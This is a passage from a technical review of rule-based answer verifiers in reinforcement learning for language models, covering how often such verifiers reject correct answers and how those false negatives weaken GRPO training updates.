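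More than twenty years later, the field still relied almost entirely on two measures. Exact match accepts an answer only if it is identical to one of the stored references, usually after a program removes punctuation and very common words. Token F1 gives partial credit, from 0 to 1, for the words that the answer and the reference share. It can score correct answers too low and wrong answers too high. The correct answer "Napoleon" scores 0 against the reference "Napoleon's". On a question about two classes of computational problems, the wrong answer "P is not equal to NP" scores 0.84 against the reference "NP is not equal to co-NP" because nearly all the words are the same.

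To measure the undercount, Bulian and colleagues collected more than 23,000 human ratings of answers that differed from the reference. The raters saw the question, the passage, the reference and the system's answer, and judged 55 percent of the pairs equivalent. Two ratings of the same pair agreed 92 percent of the time. The 55 percent is not a false-negative rate, because in part of the data the researchers paired a single answer with up to six references. The systems also mostly copied phrases from a passage, which leaves less room for variation than writing a free-form answer.

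Their remedy was a precursor to model-based verifiers. They trained BERT, a small language model, to predict the human verdict, and its predictions followed the raters' verdicts more closely than token F1 did. The task's inputs included the question and the passage.

### The claim that rules are impossible

In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim, that natural language is too diverse and complex for anyone to devise a rule-based verifier for general-domain reasoning with free-form answers. This claim supports their own method, which uses no verifier and instead rewards the policy according to the probability it assigns to the reference answer after its reasoning.

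Other papers put the point less strongly. *DARL* (2026), which also proposes training without a verifier, calls human-designed verifiers infeasible for diverse, context-dependent language. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) describes rules only as limited in general domains, and says they work well where answers have an unambiguous form and fixed rules of equivalence are easy to write.

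Yu and colleagues give their reason in a single clause. Spelled out, the argument needs roughly these steps:

1. A rule-based verifier accepts an answer only if rules written in advance connect it to the reference.
2. Correct free-form answers take too many forms for anyone to write rules that cover them all.
3. Whether a particular form is correct depends on its meaning as a reply to the question, and hand-written rules cannot work that out.
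4. Any set of rules will therefore reject some correct answers or accept some wrong ones.
5. A verifier with such errors is not good enough to set rewards.

The first step of the argument is true by definition. However, the large number of possible forms proves little by itself. A polynomial can also be written in endless ways, but each can be reduced to a standard form by steps such as expanding the brackets. No known procedure does the same for English sentences. The argument should rest on the lack of such a procedure, which "diversity" describes only loosely.

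The step about meaning is strong against a verifier that never receives the question, because the pairs in the earlier table prove that such a verifier must misjudge at least one answer. It is weaker against a program that does receive the question. A language model is also a program, and Ma and colleagues' model accepted all three of the answers that their rules rejected. So the obstacle is the effort and skill needed to write rules by hand, unlike Richardson's theorem, which limits every possible program. Yu and colleagues make the same point elsewhere in their paper, where they describe writing rules and handling edge cases as laborious.

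The word "impossible" in the last step is too strong. Yu and colleagues trained a comparison model on general-domain questions with a rule-based verifier, and it beat its starting model on all seven of their benchmarks. They also had people grade responses to 50 general questions and measured how well each kind of reward separated correct from incorrect responses, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The rules scored 0.61, which is poor but better than chance, compared with 0.95 on mathematics. The argument shows that rules for free-form answers will make many mistakes, but only training runs can show whether those mistakes are tolerable.

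### Could better rules close the gap?

Better programming can fix some of these failures in mathematics, where deleting a stray full stop or fixing a crash recovers many correct answers at almost no risk. Further gains are harder to find. Huang and colleagues note that a comprehensive set of rules takes time and subject expertise, and that even careful rules miss edge cases such as the equivalence of 0.5π and 90° in geometry. All seven classes in Xu and colleagues' taxonomy end with a subclass called "other", so they could not complete the list even for one subject and one collection of questions.

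Adding rules also produces more false positives. Suppose a programmer adds a rule that reads a comma between digits as a decimal point, so that the verifier accepts "3,14" for 3.14. If another question asks for two numbers and has the reference answer "3,14", the same rule wrongly accepts 3.14. A new algebra rule can be correct for every question, because whether two polynomials are equal doesn't depend on the question, but a new rule about wording is usually correct only for some questions, and the verifier can't identify which ones.

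A better reply is to label the questions. Ma and colleagues used a language model to tag each question in their training set with its subject, difficulty and answer type. A verifier could use such a tag to choose a suitable comparison. In the notation above, it computes $f(a, r, t)$, where $t$ is a label derived from the question. The proof that the verifier must fail then applies only to questions that share the same label, and finer labels leave fewer of those. A developer could record whether order matters, which unit the question requires, how many decimal places it allows, and the text of each option. The developer would do this once per question, before training, rather than once per rollout.

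Labels of this kind would resolve most of the ambiguous pairs in the table. The verifier could accept 45° for π/4 when any unit is allowed, reject joules as the unit of a torque, and match "thematic map" to option III. For numbers, quantities and options, such labels are a serious answer to Yu and colleagues.

Labelling the answer type helps much less with answers in words, because a label such as "short text" identifies the kind of answer to expect but gives the program no way to compare two answers. Ma and colleagues found that their rules missed correct answers most often on lists and text strings, where the form of the answer is least fixed. The rules also missed correct multiple-choice answers because the policy sometimes wrote out the option instead of giving its letter. Storing the option text would fix the multiple-choice cases, and labelling lists as ordered or unordered would fix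 some of the others, but neither change would enable a program to recognize that "he never graduated" means "no".

The remaining option is to store more than one reference. A list of accepted variants has an advantage over general rules because whoever compiles it can read the question and tailor the list to it. Bulian and colleagues found that token F1 came closer to human judgement as the number of references grew. But they considered the approach expensive, with diminishing returns, since the full set of correct answers may be large.

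A language model could now write the variants easily. To create training data, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o produce three to five equivalent forms of each mathematical reference answer. But the number of variants grows quickly. The same team used more than 1,000 patterns just to vary the sentence that states a final answer, such as "The answer is B", by combining different phrasings, separators and symbols around the answer. A good normaliser can remove most of those differences, but it can't do the same for a sentence about the causes of a war, where the content itself varies.

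There is little direct evidence on how much training would benefit from longer lists. Gupta and Joshi report that adding equivalent reference answers brought only a slight improvement in VeriFree, another method that rewards the policy for the probability it gives to the reference. VeriFree has no rule-based verifier, and a probability can already give some credit to a near match, so lists might help more with a strict string comparison. They would still cover only the wordings someone thought of beforehand, and the policy can produce others.

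## How often correct answers are rejected, in mathematics and beyond it

Huang and colleagues measured the recall of the verl, Qwen-Math and Math-Verify checkers. They drew 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets used for reinforcement learning, and gathered 2,000 responses per dataset from four models. GPT-4o saw each question and its reference answer and judged whether the response's final answer was correct. The table covers the responses of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1. Its last row comes from a further test on WebInstruct-Verified, the general-domain dataset that Ma and colleagues built.

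| Recall on | verl | Qwen-Math | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| DeepScaleR | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| ORZ-Math | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Average of these four | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

Precision was at least 0.99 in mathematics and 0.98 on WebInstruct-Verified, so an accepted answer was almost always right.

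The paper's introduction gives an average recall of 86 percent for the string-matching verl checker, which means it rejects 14 percent of correct answers. Qwen-Math and Math-Verify reject 7 or 8 percent. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparable result from another study, in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and accepted no wrong ones.

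On WebInstruct-Verified, the best of the three checkers rejects 42 percent of correct answers and the worst rejects 65 percent. The checkers also rank differently than they do in mathematics, where Qwen-Math and Math-Verify are nearly equal. On WebInstruct-Verified, Qwen-Math is 11 percentage points ahead, so a developer can't use a checker's record in mathematics to choose one for general questions.

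### Why recall falls as the model improves

Huang and colleagues also ran Math-Verify on the responses of weaker models, and its recall was higher than on the two models that write long chains of reasoning, where it averaged only 0.92. They explain that stronger models solve complex questions that weaker ones can't, and that rules often misjudge the answers to those questions.

Suppose, for example, that a verifier accepts 97 percent of correct answers to easy questions, which are mostly plain numbers, and 70 percent of correct answers to hard questions, which are often long expressions. A weak model solves 60 easy questions and no hard ones, so the verifier's recall on its answers is 97 percent. A strong model solves 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones. The verifier accepts about 78 of the easy answers and 14 of the hard ones, so recall drops to 92 percent. The verifier is the same in both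 cases, but recall counts only correct answers, so hard questions lower it only when the model solves some of them.

A policy also gets stronger during training, so a recall figure measured at the start of a run may overstate recall by the end. This decline depends on hard questions having awkward answers, so it should not occur in a dataset where every answer is a whole number.

### Fifty thousand answers that Gemini approved

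Ma and colleagues report a lower acceptance rate for general questions. They tested two verifiers on 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, had judged correct. Their rule-based verifier, built on Math-Verify, accepted 22.2 percent of the answers, while their model-based verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, accepted 78.7 percent.

The model-based verifier's advantage over the rules also varied by subject. It was particularly large in physics and engineering, where answers take many forms, and smaller in economics, where more of the questions are multiple choice. Subject therefore seems to matter mainly because it affects the form of the answers. The rules could well do as badly on an economics dataset that asked for explanations in words as they do on physics.

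The 78.7 percent needs more caution than the 22.2 percent. Ma and colleagues trained their verifier on solutions that Gemini had generated and on Gemini's verdicts about them, then scored it by its agreement with Gemini. The score therefore partly measures how well a small model has learned to copy Gemini, including its mistakes. The rules had no such training. The sample also contains only answers that Gemini approved, so a verifier that accepted everything would score 100 percent, and the comparison doesn't measure how many wrong answers either verifier accepts.

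### A share of rejections is not a false-negative rate

Xu and colleagues report that 87,000 of the 226,000 responses their rule-based verifier rejected, or 38.5 percent, were correct. Their taxonomy is based on these false negatives. The paper's abstract wrongly describes the 38.5 percent as a share of all model-generated responses.

The false-negative rate has a different denominator, the number of correct answers. The two measures can differ widely, as these invented figures for a strong and a weak policy show.

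| Illustration | Strong policy | Weak policy |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accepted (all correct) | 780 | 100 |
| Rejected | 220 | 900 |
| Rejected although correct | 85 | 347 |
| Share of rejections that were correct | 39% | 39% |
| False-negative rate | 85 of 865, or 10% | 347 of 447, or 78% |

The strong policy makes few mistakes, so even a modest number of wrongly rejected answers makes up a large share of its rejections. Xu and colleagues' data probably resemble the strong policy's column. Their model made four attempts at each of more than 250,000 problems, or about a million responses. If the rules accepted most of the responses they did not reject, the false-negative rate was about 10 percent, which would agree well with Huang and colleagues' results in mathematics.

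If a verifier accepts a share $a$ of all responses, makes almost no false acceptances, and a share $s$ of its rejections are correct, then

$$\text{false-negative rate} = \frac{s(1-a)}{a + s(1-a)}$$

A developer can read $a$ from the training log and estimate $s$ by having someone check a random sample of rejections.

In *StudyBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad-level problems, the rules accepted 739 of 6,720 answers from Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. A second language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reviewed the 5,981 rejected answers and judged 1,753 of them, or 29.3 percent, correct. That share is lower than Xu and colleagues found, but the false-negative rate is far higher, because the rules rejected 1,753 of 2,492 correct answers, or about 70 percent. The rules rejected most correct answers even though they already choose their comparison by answer type, which was one of the more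 promising remedies for rigid rules. However, the 6,720 answers are repeated attempts at only 280 sub-problems, so a few awkward reference answers could have a large effect.

Xu and colleagues also measured rejections during training, with all rollouts as a third denominator. On average, about 20 percent of rollouts were correct answers that the rules rejected. If the policy had been right half the time, that would have been 40 percent of its correct answers. By the end of training, 46.7 percent of the questions had produced at least one false negative with one policy and 50.5 percent with another. These percentages are cumulative, so they can only rise, even if the verifier's recall stays constant, though Xu and colleagues suggest that they rose because the policies explored more varied answer formats.

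### Tests with human labels

In the studies so far, language models decided which answers were correct. People did so in the test by Yu and colleagues that gave the rules 0.61 on general questions and 0.95 in mathematics. That score, based on eight responses to each question, is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct response receives a higher reward than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. When the reward is only 0 or 1, many pairs tie, and the measure reduces to

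$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{R - F}{2}$$

where $R$ is recall and $F$ is the false-positive rate. The score of 0.61 therefore means that recall exceeded the false-positive rate by only 0.22. If the rules accepted almost no wrong answers, they accepted about 22 percent of the correct ones, which is very close to Ma and colleagues' figure. By the same calculation, their 0.95 in mathematics implies a recall of at least 90 percent.

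Yu and colleagues also tested Ma and colleagues' verifier. It scored 0.69 on the general questions, beating the rules by much less than it did in the comparison with Gemini's verdicts. In mathematics it scored 0.92, slightly below the rules. The sample of fifty questions is small, and Yu and colleagues kept only questions with both correct and wrong responses. But unlike the earlier comparison, this test doesn't favor a verifier trained on Gemini's verdicts.

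*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest human-labelled test of a rule-based verifier outside mathematics. It has 1,000 questions in mathematics, logic and general reasoning from 41 sources, each paired with one correct and one wrong response. At least two people judged every response. Because half the responses are wrong, a program that rejects everything is 50 percent accurate. Accuracy also follows the same formula as the AUC, so recall must be at least (2 × accuracy) − 1.

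| Answer type | Math-Verify's accuracy | Recall is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 85.6% | 71% |
| Algebraic expression | 75.6% | 51% |
| Multiple choice | 55.0% | 10% |
| Text | 51.6% | 3% |

On text answers, Math-Verify did barely better than a program that rejects everything. Most language models did clearly better. The best overall, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored 91.4 percent on text and 95.9 percent across all answer types. But Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with 1 billion parameters, scored only 44.2 percent overall, which is worse than rejecting everything.

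Yan and colleagues also built a harder set, on which Math-Verify scored 76.0 percent and GPT-4o 72.6 percent. This result gives limited support for rules over language models, because the set consists of responses on which five strong language models split three to two, which makes it difficult for language models by construction. In addition, 709 of the 1,000 responses are wrong, so a verifier that rejected every response would score 70.9 percent.

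Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had subject experts label answers to about 4,000 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology for a separate benchmark, also called *VerifyBench*. They tested only model-based verifiers. Ma and colleagues' verifier, when given the full response and allowed to reason, accepted 93 percent of the correct answers. However, its overall accuracy was only 79 percent. Since a little over half the responses were wrong, it must have accepted nearly a third of the wrong ones, a weakness that the comparison with Gemini could not reveal.

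Some of these verifiers had the most trouble with mathematics, the subject that suits rules best. One 8-billion-parameter model from the xVerify family, which Chen and colleagues trained to judge answers, accepted 96.5 percent of correct answers in chemistry but only 55.8 percent in mathematics. One likely reason is that this model judges answers without writing out any working. It can match "sodium chloride" to "NaCl" that way, but checking whether two long mathematical expressions are equivalent may take several lines of algebra. A symbolic program can do that algebra easily but can't match chemical names to formulas.

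Rule-based verifiers can also fail on advanced mathematics. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) used graduate-level problems in mathematics, physics and engineering whose answers are objects such as matrices, sets and piecewise functions. They sampled 200 answers on which Math-Verify and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, disagreed. People settled 168 of these cases, and o3 was right in 94 percent of them. In one false negative, Math-Verify rejected −4in when the reference answer was −4ni, because the two used different LaTeX commands for the imaginary unit.

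Math-Verify also accepted at least 83 wrong answers in the sample from Aggarwal and colleagues, since people judged 93 of the 168 answers to be wrong and Math-Verify was right on only 10 of the 168. Aggarwal and colleagues chose the cases for disagreement, with equal numbers in each direction, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often Math-Verify accepts wrong answers. But the near-perfect precision that Huang and colleagues measured on short answers may not carry over to answers as complex as these.

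### How reliable are labels made by language models?

If a language model labels a wrong answer as correct and the rules reject it, the study counts that rejection as a false negative. Lenient labels therefore overstate how often the rules reject correct answers.

Huang and colleagues had two people relabel 1,000 examples, 200 from each of their five datasets. The human labels agreed closely with GPT-4o's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Measured against the human labels, GPT-4o's labels on WebInstruct-Verified had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.95. This means their precision was at least about 0.90, so at most a tenth of the answers that GPT-4o called correct were wrong. Even if Math-Verify had rejected all of these wrongly labeled answers, its true recall on that dataset would be 0.52 instead of 0.47,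 so label errors can't explain why it rejects about half of the correct answers.

Labelling errors matter more in mathematics because fewer correct answers appear to be rejected there. On Skywork-OR1 the F1 score was 0.97, and the same worst case would raise Math-Verify's recall from 0.88 to 0.93. Up to half of the apparent false negatives on that dataset could thus be labelling mistakes, though the worst case is unlikely. The two people who checked the labels followed the same instructions as GPT-4o, so any leniency in the instructions would affect both sets of labels.

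Xu and colleagues were stricter, counting an answer as correct only when two models agreed that it was. They reviewed 200 such answers by hand and found one mistake, which suggests that nearly all of the 87,000 are real false negatives. The review didn't measure how many correct answers the two models missed, so the true share of correct answers among the rejections may be above 38.5 percent.

Other judges may be more lenient. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) compares o3 with three rule-based checkers and shows o3 giving full credit for a set of solutions that was only partly correct. A study that used such verdicts as labels would count a correct rejection by the rules as an error. The 94 percent that Aggarwal and colleagues found suggests that this is uncommon, at least for o3 with their instructions. The *StudyBench* figures had no comparable human check. The perfect precision reported for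 its rules is assumed, since no second judge checked the answers they accepted.

Human labels have limits too. Li and colleagues' experts agreed with one another at rates of 0.88 to 0.92. Nearly all of these studies also take the reference answer as correct. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which 16.4 percent of the answers that were supposed to be wrong were correct, because the references were incomplete or the equivalence check had failed.

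### Why the figures differ

When the results for questions beyond standard mathematics are all expressed as recall, they still vary widely.

| Questions | Who judged correctness | Recall of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| WebInstruct-Verified | GPT-4o | 35–58% |
| General questions, 50,000 approved answers | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% |
| General questions, 50 questions | People | At least 22% |
| Olympiad-level sub-problems | The rules, then DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 30% |
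| Mixed reasoning, multiple-choice answers | People | At least 10% |
| Mixed reasoning, text answers | People | At least 3% |

The mix of answer types explains much of the range in recall, as Yan and colleagues' results show most clearly. A rule-based verifier will have much higher recall on a dataset with many numerical answers than on one with many text answers, even if both cover the same subject.

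The answers also came from different models, 22 in Yan and colleagues' study and one for Huang and colleagues' figures in the table. A model trained on mathematics may put only a value in the box, while a general assistant may write a full sentence, which is much harder to match with rules.

Answer extraction also affects the count. Xu and colleagues kept only responses with a boxed answer, so their figures cover only failures of comparison. They leave out correct answers outside a box, some of which would go unrewarded in practice.

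The first two rows of the table are the hardest to reconcile. Huang and colleagues measured 47 percent for Math-Verify on Ma and colleagues' question collection, while Ma and colleagues measured 22 percent for rules built on the same program. Differences in the answering models, the judges, the way answers were extracted and the program's settings could each account for part of the gap. In Xin's audit, changing the settings reversed about half the verdicts.

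## What one rejected answer does to a training update

GRPO computes each rollout's advantage relative to the others in its group, so when the verifier rejects one correct answer, the advantages of all the rollouts in that group change.

Suppose the policy attempts the friction problem, whose reference answer is "4.9 J", eight times. Four attempts are wrong. Of the four correct ones, one ends in "4.9 J" and three end in "4.9 N·m", which the rules reject. The one accepted attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65, and the other seven get about −0.38 each, although three of them are correct. (These figures use the population standard deviation; the sample standard deviation would give +2.47 and −0.35.) With a perfect verifier, all four correct attempts would have got +1.

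| Correct answers accepted, out of four | Advantage of each accepted answer | Advantage of each rejected answer | Sum over the four correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +4.00 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 | +3.10 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +2.31 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +1.51 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column roughly measures how strongly the group pushes the policy towards correct answers. If $c$ of the $G$ rollouts are correct, and the verifier accepts $k$ of those and no wrong ones, the sum is $(G-c)\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. This is never negative, so false negatives can weaken the push towards correct answers as a class, even to zero, but they can't reverse it.

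### Lost signal and a push against correct answers

An individual correct answer can fare worse than correct answers as a whole. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so the update penalizes the sound reasoning in the three rejected rollouts along with "N·m". If all four correct rollouts contain the same line of working in the same context, that line still gains on balance, because +2.65 outweighs three times −0.38. The rollouts differ only at the unit, where the update favors "J" over "N·m". The policy therefore learns some physics from this group, but also a preference for writing the unit as "J".

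That preference may be harmless, or even useful if it leads the policy to write answers that the rules can parse. But real rollouts seldom share wording so neatly, and an update to one response also changes the probability of similar ones. A theorem in *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) shows that in GRPO, a rewarded response gains less probability the more closely the penalised responses resemble it. This resemblance depends on the model's internal representations and its prediction errors at each token. A correct answer rejected for its wording is likely to closely resemble the accepted one, so the rejection should also reduce how much probability the accepted rollout gains.

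*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) proposes a lighter penalty on tokens in incorrect responses when penalizing them makes correct responses less likely. This would probably also reduce the penalty on wrongly rejected answers, since their tokens are likely to meet that condition.

Now suppose all four correct rollouts end in "4.9 N·m". Every reward is 0, so every advantage is 0, and the rewards push the policy neither toward the four correct solutions nor away from them. Only the penalty for moving away from the earlier copy of the policy still acts on this group, and according to *VeriGate* (2026) that can cause drift, or even unlearning, on hard questions.

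The two harms need different remedies, and a remedy for one can worsen the other. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, replaced the group comparison with a fixed advantage of +1 for an accepted answer and −1 for a rejected one, so that an all-wrong group trains the policy away from the answers it just wrote. In groups of four, fixed advantages raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on the arithmetic test GSM8K from 25.5 percent to 73.8 percent, while group comparison raised it to 28.4 percent. GSM8K has numerical answers, which rules check well. On the friction problem with every correct answer rejected, the fixed scheme would give −1 to all eight rollouts and push the policy away from the four correct ones at full strength.

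### How often a whole group scores zero

According to Nie and colleagues, if the policy answers a question correctly with probability $p$ and the rollouts are independent, all $G$ rewards are identical with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. The second term is the probability that all of them are 0. Suppose $p$ is 0.3 for every question and the verifier's recall is 0.47, the figure Huang and colleagues measured for Math-Verify on general-domain questions. The number of groups of eight that score zero then depends on how the wrongly rejected answers are distributed among the groups.

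If the verifier rejects each correct answer independently with probability 0.53, a rollout earns a reward with probability 0.3 × 0.47 = 0.141, and the chance that all eight rollouts receive zero reward is $0.859^8$. If instead the rules can never match the reference for 53 percent of the questions but work perfectly on the rest, the chance is $0.53 + 0.47 \times 0.7^8$.

| Verifier | All eight rewards are 0 | Rewards differ |
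|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 5.8% | 94.2% |
| Recall 0.47, independent rejections | 29.6% | 70.4% |
| Recall 0.47, 53% of questions unmatchable | 55.7% | 44.3% |

The two imperfect verifiers have the same recall but harm training differently. With unmatchable questions, more than half of the groups provide no training signal, but the rest contain no errors. Independent rejections leave many more groups with a training signal, but many of those groups penalise correct answers.

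Independent rejections and unmatchable questions each remove roughly half of the push towards correct answers. Averaged over all groups, the sum of advantages over correct answers is 3.30 with the perfect verifier, 1.76 with independent rejections and 1.55 with unmatchable questions.

A larger group reduces only the all-zero groups caused by independent rejections. With 16 rollouts per question, the share of all-zero groups falls from 29.6 to 8.8 percent if all rejections are independent. If some questions have references that no attempt will match, the share falls only to 53.2 percent.

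Even before a verifier's false negatives add to the problem, real runs have more same-reward groups than this calculation suggests, because questions differ in difficulty. The curve $p^G + (1-p)^G$ bends upwards, so a mixture of very hard and very easy questions produces more such groups than uniform questions with the same average. Nie and colleagues logged 800 groups of four rollouts in one GSM8K run. If every question had a 25 percent success rate, 32 percent of the groups would have had matching rewards and been useless, but the actual share was 69 percent, including 55 percent in which every answer failed.

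Some training systems discard same-reward groups and draw new questions until the batch is full. This keeps the batch informative but requires more rollouts, and false negatives distort which questions remain. Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, go further and keep only questions of medium difficulty, for example those with a measured success rate between 0.25 and 0.75. A question the policy gets right half the time is ideal by that standard, but at a recall of 0.47 its measured rate averages 0.235, so the filter would tend to drop it. A question the policy gets right 90 percent of the time would average 0.42 and usually stay in.

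### Why hard questions lose most

When success is rare, a group usually contains one correct rollout or none. At a success rate of 5 percent, about a third of groups of eight contain both correct and wrong answers, and 83 percent of those mixed groups contain exactly one correct answer. If the verifier rejects that answer, all eight rollouts receive the same reward and the group provides no training signal. These are also the groups in which a correct answer earns the largest advantage, +2.65.

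*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) approximates the chance of a mixed group as $Gp$ when $p$ is small. If the verifier has recall $R$ and its rejections are independent, the chance falls to about $GpR$, so a verifier that misses half of the correct answers also removes about half of the useful groups. On easier questions, other correct rollouts can make up for a rejected one.

| True success rate | Mixed groups, perfect verifier | Mixed groups, recall 0.47 |
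|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33.7% | 17.3% |
| 30% | 94.2% | 70.4% |
| 90% | 57.0% | 98.7% |

The bottom row shows that false negatives increase the number of mixed groups on easy questions. With a perfect verifier, 43 percent of the groups at a 90 percent success rate are entirely correct and provide no training signal. Random rejections split nearly all of these groups into accepted and rejected answers, so the update favors some correct rollouts over others for no good reason. A developer who monitors only the share of mixed groups would mistake this for an improvement.

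The calculation also overstates the verifier's performance on hard questions because it uses the same recall for every question. Huang and colleagues found that rules misjudge answers to complex questions more often, so recall is probably lowest where a single rejection does the most harm to the training update.

### Rejections that come in clusters

Rollouts in a group share a question and a reference answer, so the verifier is likely to fail on several of them together. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, tested this on 24,998 groups of eight rollouts that Qwen2.5-1.5B generated on three mathematics datasets. The intraclass correlation of verifier errors was 0.53, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.50 to 0.56. A correlation of 0 would mean that errors are no more alike within a group than between groups, and 1 would mean that the verifier is wrong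 on either all or none of the rollouts in each group.

A standard formula from survey sampling converts a correlation $\rho$ into an effective number of independent observations:

$$G_{\text{eff}} = \frac{G}{1 + (G-1)\rho} = \frac{8}{1 + 7 \times 0.53} \approx 1.7$$

Eight verdicts give about as much information about the verifier's errors as 1.7 independent verdicts would, so averaging over the group does little to cancel those errors.

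The correlation varied with the form of the answer. It was about zero for answers with a unit in text, 0.09 for trailing whitespace, 0.47 for fractions, 0.66 for intervals and 0.69 for square roots. This fits the idea that the rules fail on some reference answers however the policy writes its answer, while formatting slips vary between rollouts.

The 0.53 correlation probably overstates how much the verifier's own failures cluster. Xin computed it from the rules' verdicts, without labels showing which answers were correct. Eight rejections for one question could therefore mean that the question was too hard for the policy or that the rules couldn't match its reference answer. Xin acknowledges that difficulty may account for part of the correlation but does not try to separate the two effects. Gupta and Joshi repeat this caveat in their survey.

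If we take the 0.53 correlation between errors on correct answers at face value, about 43 percent of groups in the earlier example would score all zeros, compared with 29.6 percent for independent rejections and 55.7 percent for unmatchable questions. This assumes that recall averages 0.47 and varies between questions following a beta distribution. If difficulty explains much of the correlation, the true figure is closer to 30 percent.

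Xin also recalculated the advantages under four sets of rules, from exact string matching to a flexible numerical comparison. Switching between sets changed the sign of at least one advantage in no more than 0.83 percent of groups. This suggests that the choice between these rules matters little for this model's answers, but the comparison misses any correct answer that all four reject.

### Measurements from two training runs

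Xu and colleagues checked the rules against correctness labels during training. They trained two 7-billion-parameter base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on 5,000 difficult mathematics questions, with eight rollouts per question and 128 questions per batch. The rule-based Prime Verifier set the rewards. Two language models later checked the rollouts, but their verdicts did not affect training.

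Wrong rejections made up about 20 percent of rollouts and had affected roughly half of the questions by the end of training. They did the most damage to whole groups early on, when the rules found no correct rollout for about 50 percent of questions and the language models found none for 35 percent. About three in ten of the groups whose rollouts the rules had all rejected therefore contained a correct answer, and GRPO learned nothing from them. The gap narrowed later in training.

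The questions may have been unusually prone to false negatives, because Xu and colleagues selected them partly for the low success rates of other models. A low measured rate can mean that a question is hard or that the checker can't match its answer. But these were mathematics questions, the subject that suits rules best. These studies include no comparable count of lost groups for a general-domain run, but the lower recall there suggests that the count would be higher.

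Relabelling also can't show how the policy would have developed with better rewards, because a policy that had learned from the lost groups would have produced different rollouts at the next step. The 15-point gap therefore measures lost opportunities to learn at a given moment, not lost accuracy.

### Does a bigger step mean faster learning?

Xu and colleagues support their measurements with a theorem. It concerns the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero if they are identical. They define the "step-wise learnability" of a policy at step $k$ as the divergence between the policy before the step and the policy after it:

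$$D_k = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{k-1} \,\|\, \pi_k)$$

The theorem states that $D_k$ is larger at every step with true rewards than with rewards that contain false negatives. The paper concludes from this that false negatives slow convergence.

The theorem assumes that the success rate under true rewards keeps rising and, at every step, exceeds the accepted share under faulty rewards. The proof also requires this success rate to grow by a factor of less than two at each step. It relies on a further, unstated assumption that the gap between the true and faulty runs stays constant from one step to the next, because it subtracts the same gap from the success rates at two consecutive steps.

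The bigger problem is the definition, which Xu and colleagues credit to Bae and colleagues. Bae and colleagues instead measured the divergence between the initial policy and the best policy attainable under the reward, which indicates how much the model can still learn from a question. The distance the policy moves in one step measures how much it changed, whether or not it improved.

A small calculation shows how far apart the two can be. The proof uses an idealised GRPO update from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025). If a share $p$ of the policy's answers earns a reward, the update multiplies the probability of each rewarded answer by $e^{\sqrt{(1-p)/p}/\beta}$ and that of each unrewarded answer by $e^{-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}/\beta}$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The exponents contain the usual GRPO advantages for a very large group, and $\beta$ sets the strength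 of the drift penalty. The table applies one such step to the running example, with a success rate of 0.3, a recall of 0.47 and $\beta = 5$, which keeps the step small.

| | Before | After, true rewards | After, with false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in a form the rules accept | 14.1% | 18.7% | 22.6% |
| Correct, in a form the rules reject | 15.9% | 21.1% | 14.3% |
| All correct answers | 30.0% | 39.9% | 36.9% |
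| KL divergence of the step | | 0.0211 | 0.0229 |

With false negatives, the policy moves slightly further, but its true success rate rises by 6.9 points instead of 9.9 because part of the movement replaces one correct wording with another. The example satisfies every condition that Xu and colleagues state, yet it contradicts the theorem's conclusion for this step. It breaks only the unstated condition, since the gap grows from 15.9 to 17.3 points. False negatives slow learning in this example, but the size of the step is not evidence of that.

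*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a sounder argument, because its theorem concerns the true reward directly. It proves that the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount has a lower bound proportional to the variance of the training reward to the power −1/3, so the bound grows as the variance shrinks. For a reward of 0 or 1, the variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the accepted share. In the running example, the variance falls from 0.21 to 0.12 with independent rejections and to 0.10 with unmatchable questions, which raises the bound by about 20 and 29 percent, respectively.

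These percentages apply to the minimum training time, and actual training may take much longer in every case. The theorem also assumes exact gradients of the average reward, whereas GRPO works from a few samples and divides by the reward's standard deviation, which partly offsets a low variance. The bound is also uninformative for easy questions, where rejections raise the variance. At a success rate of 90 percent and a recall of 0.47, the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.24, and the increase comes entirely from differences in reward between correct answers.

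## Random and systematic rejections over a whole training run

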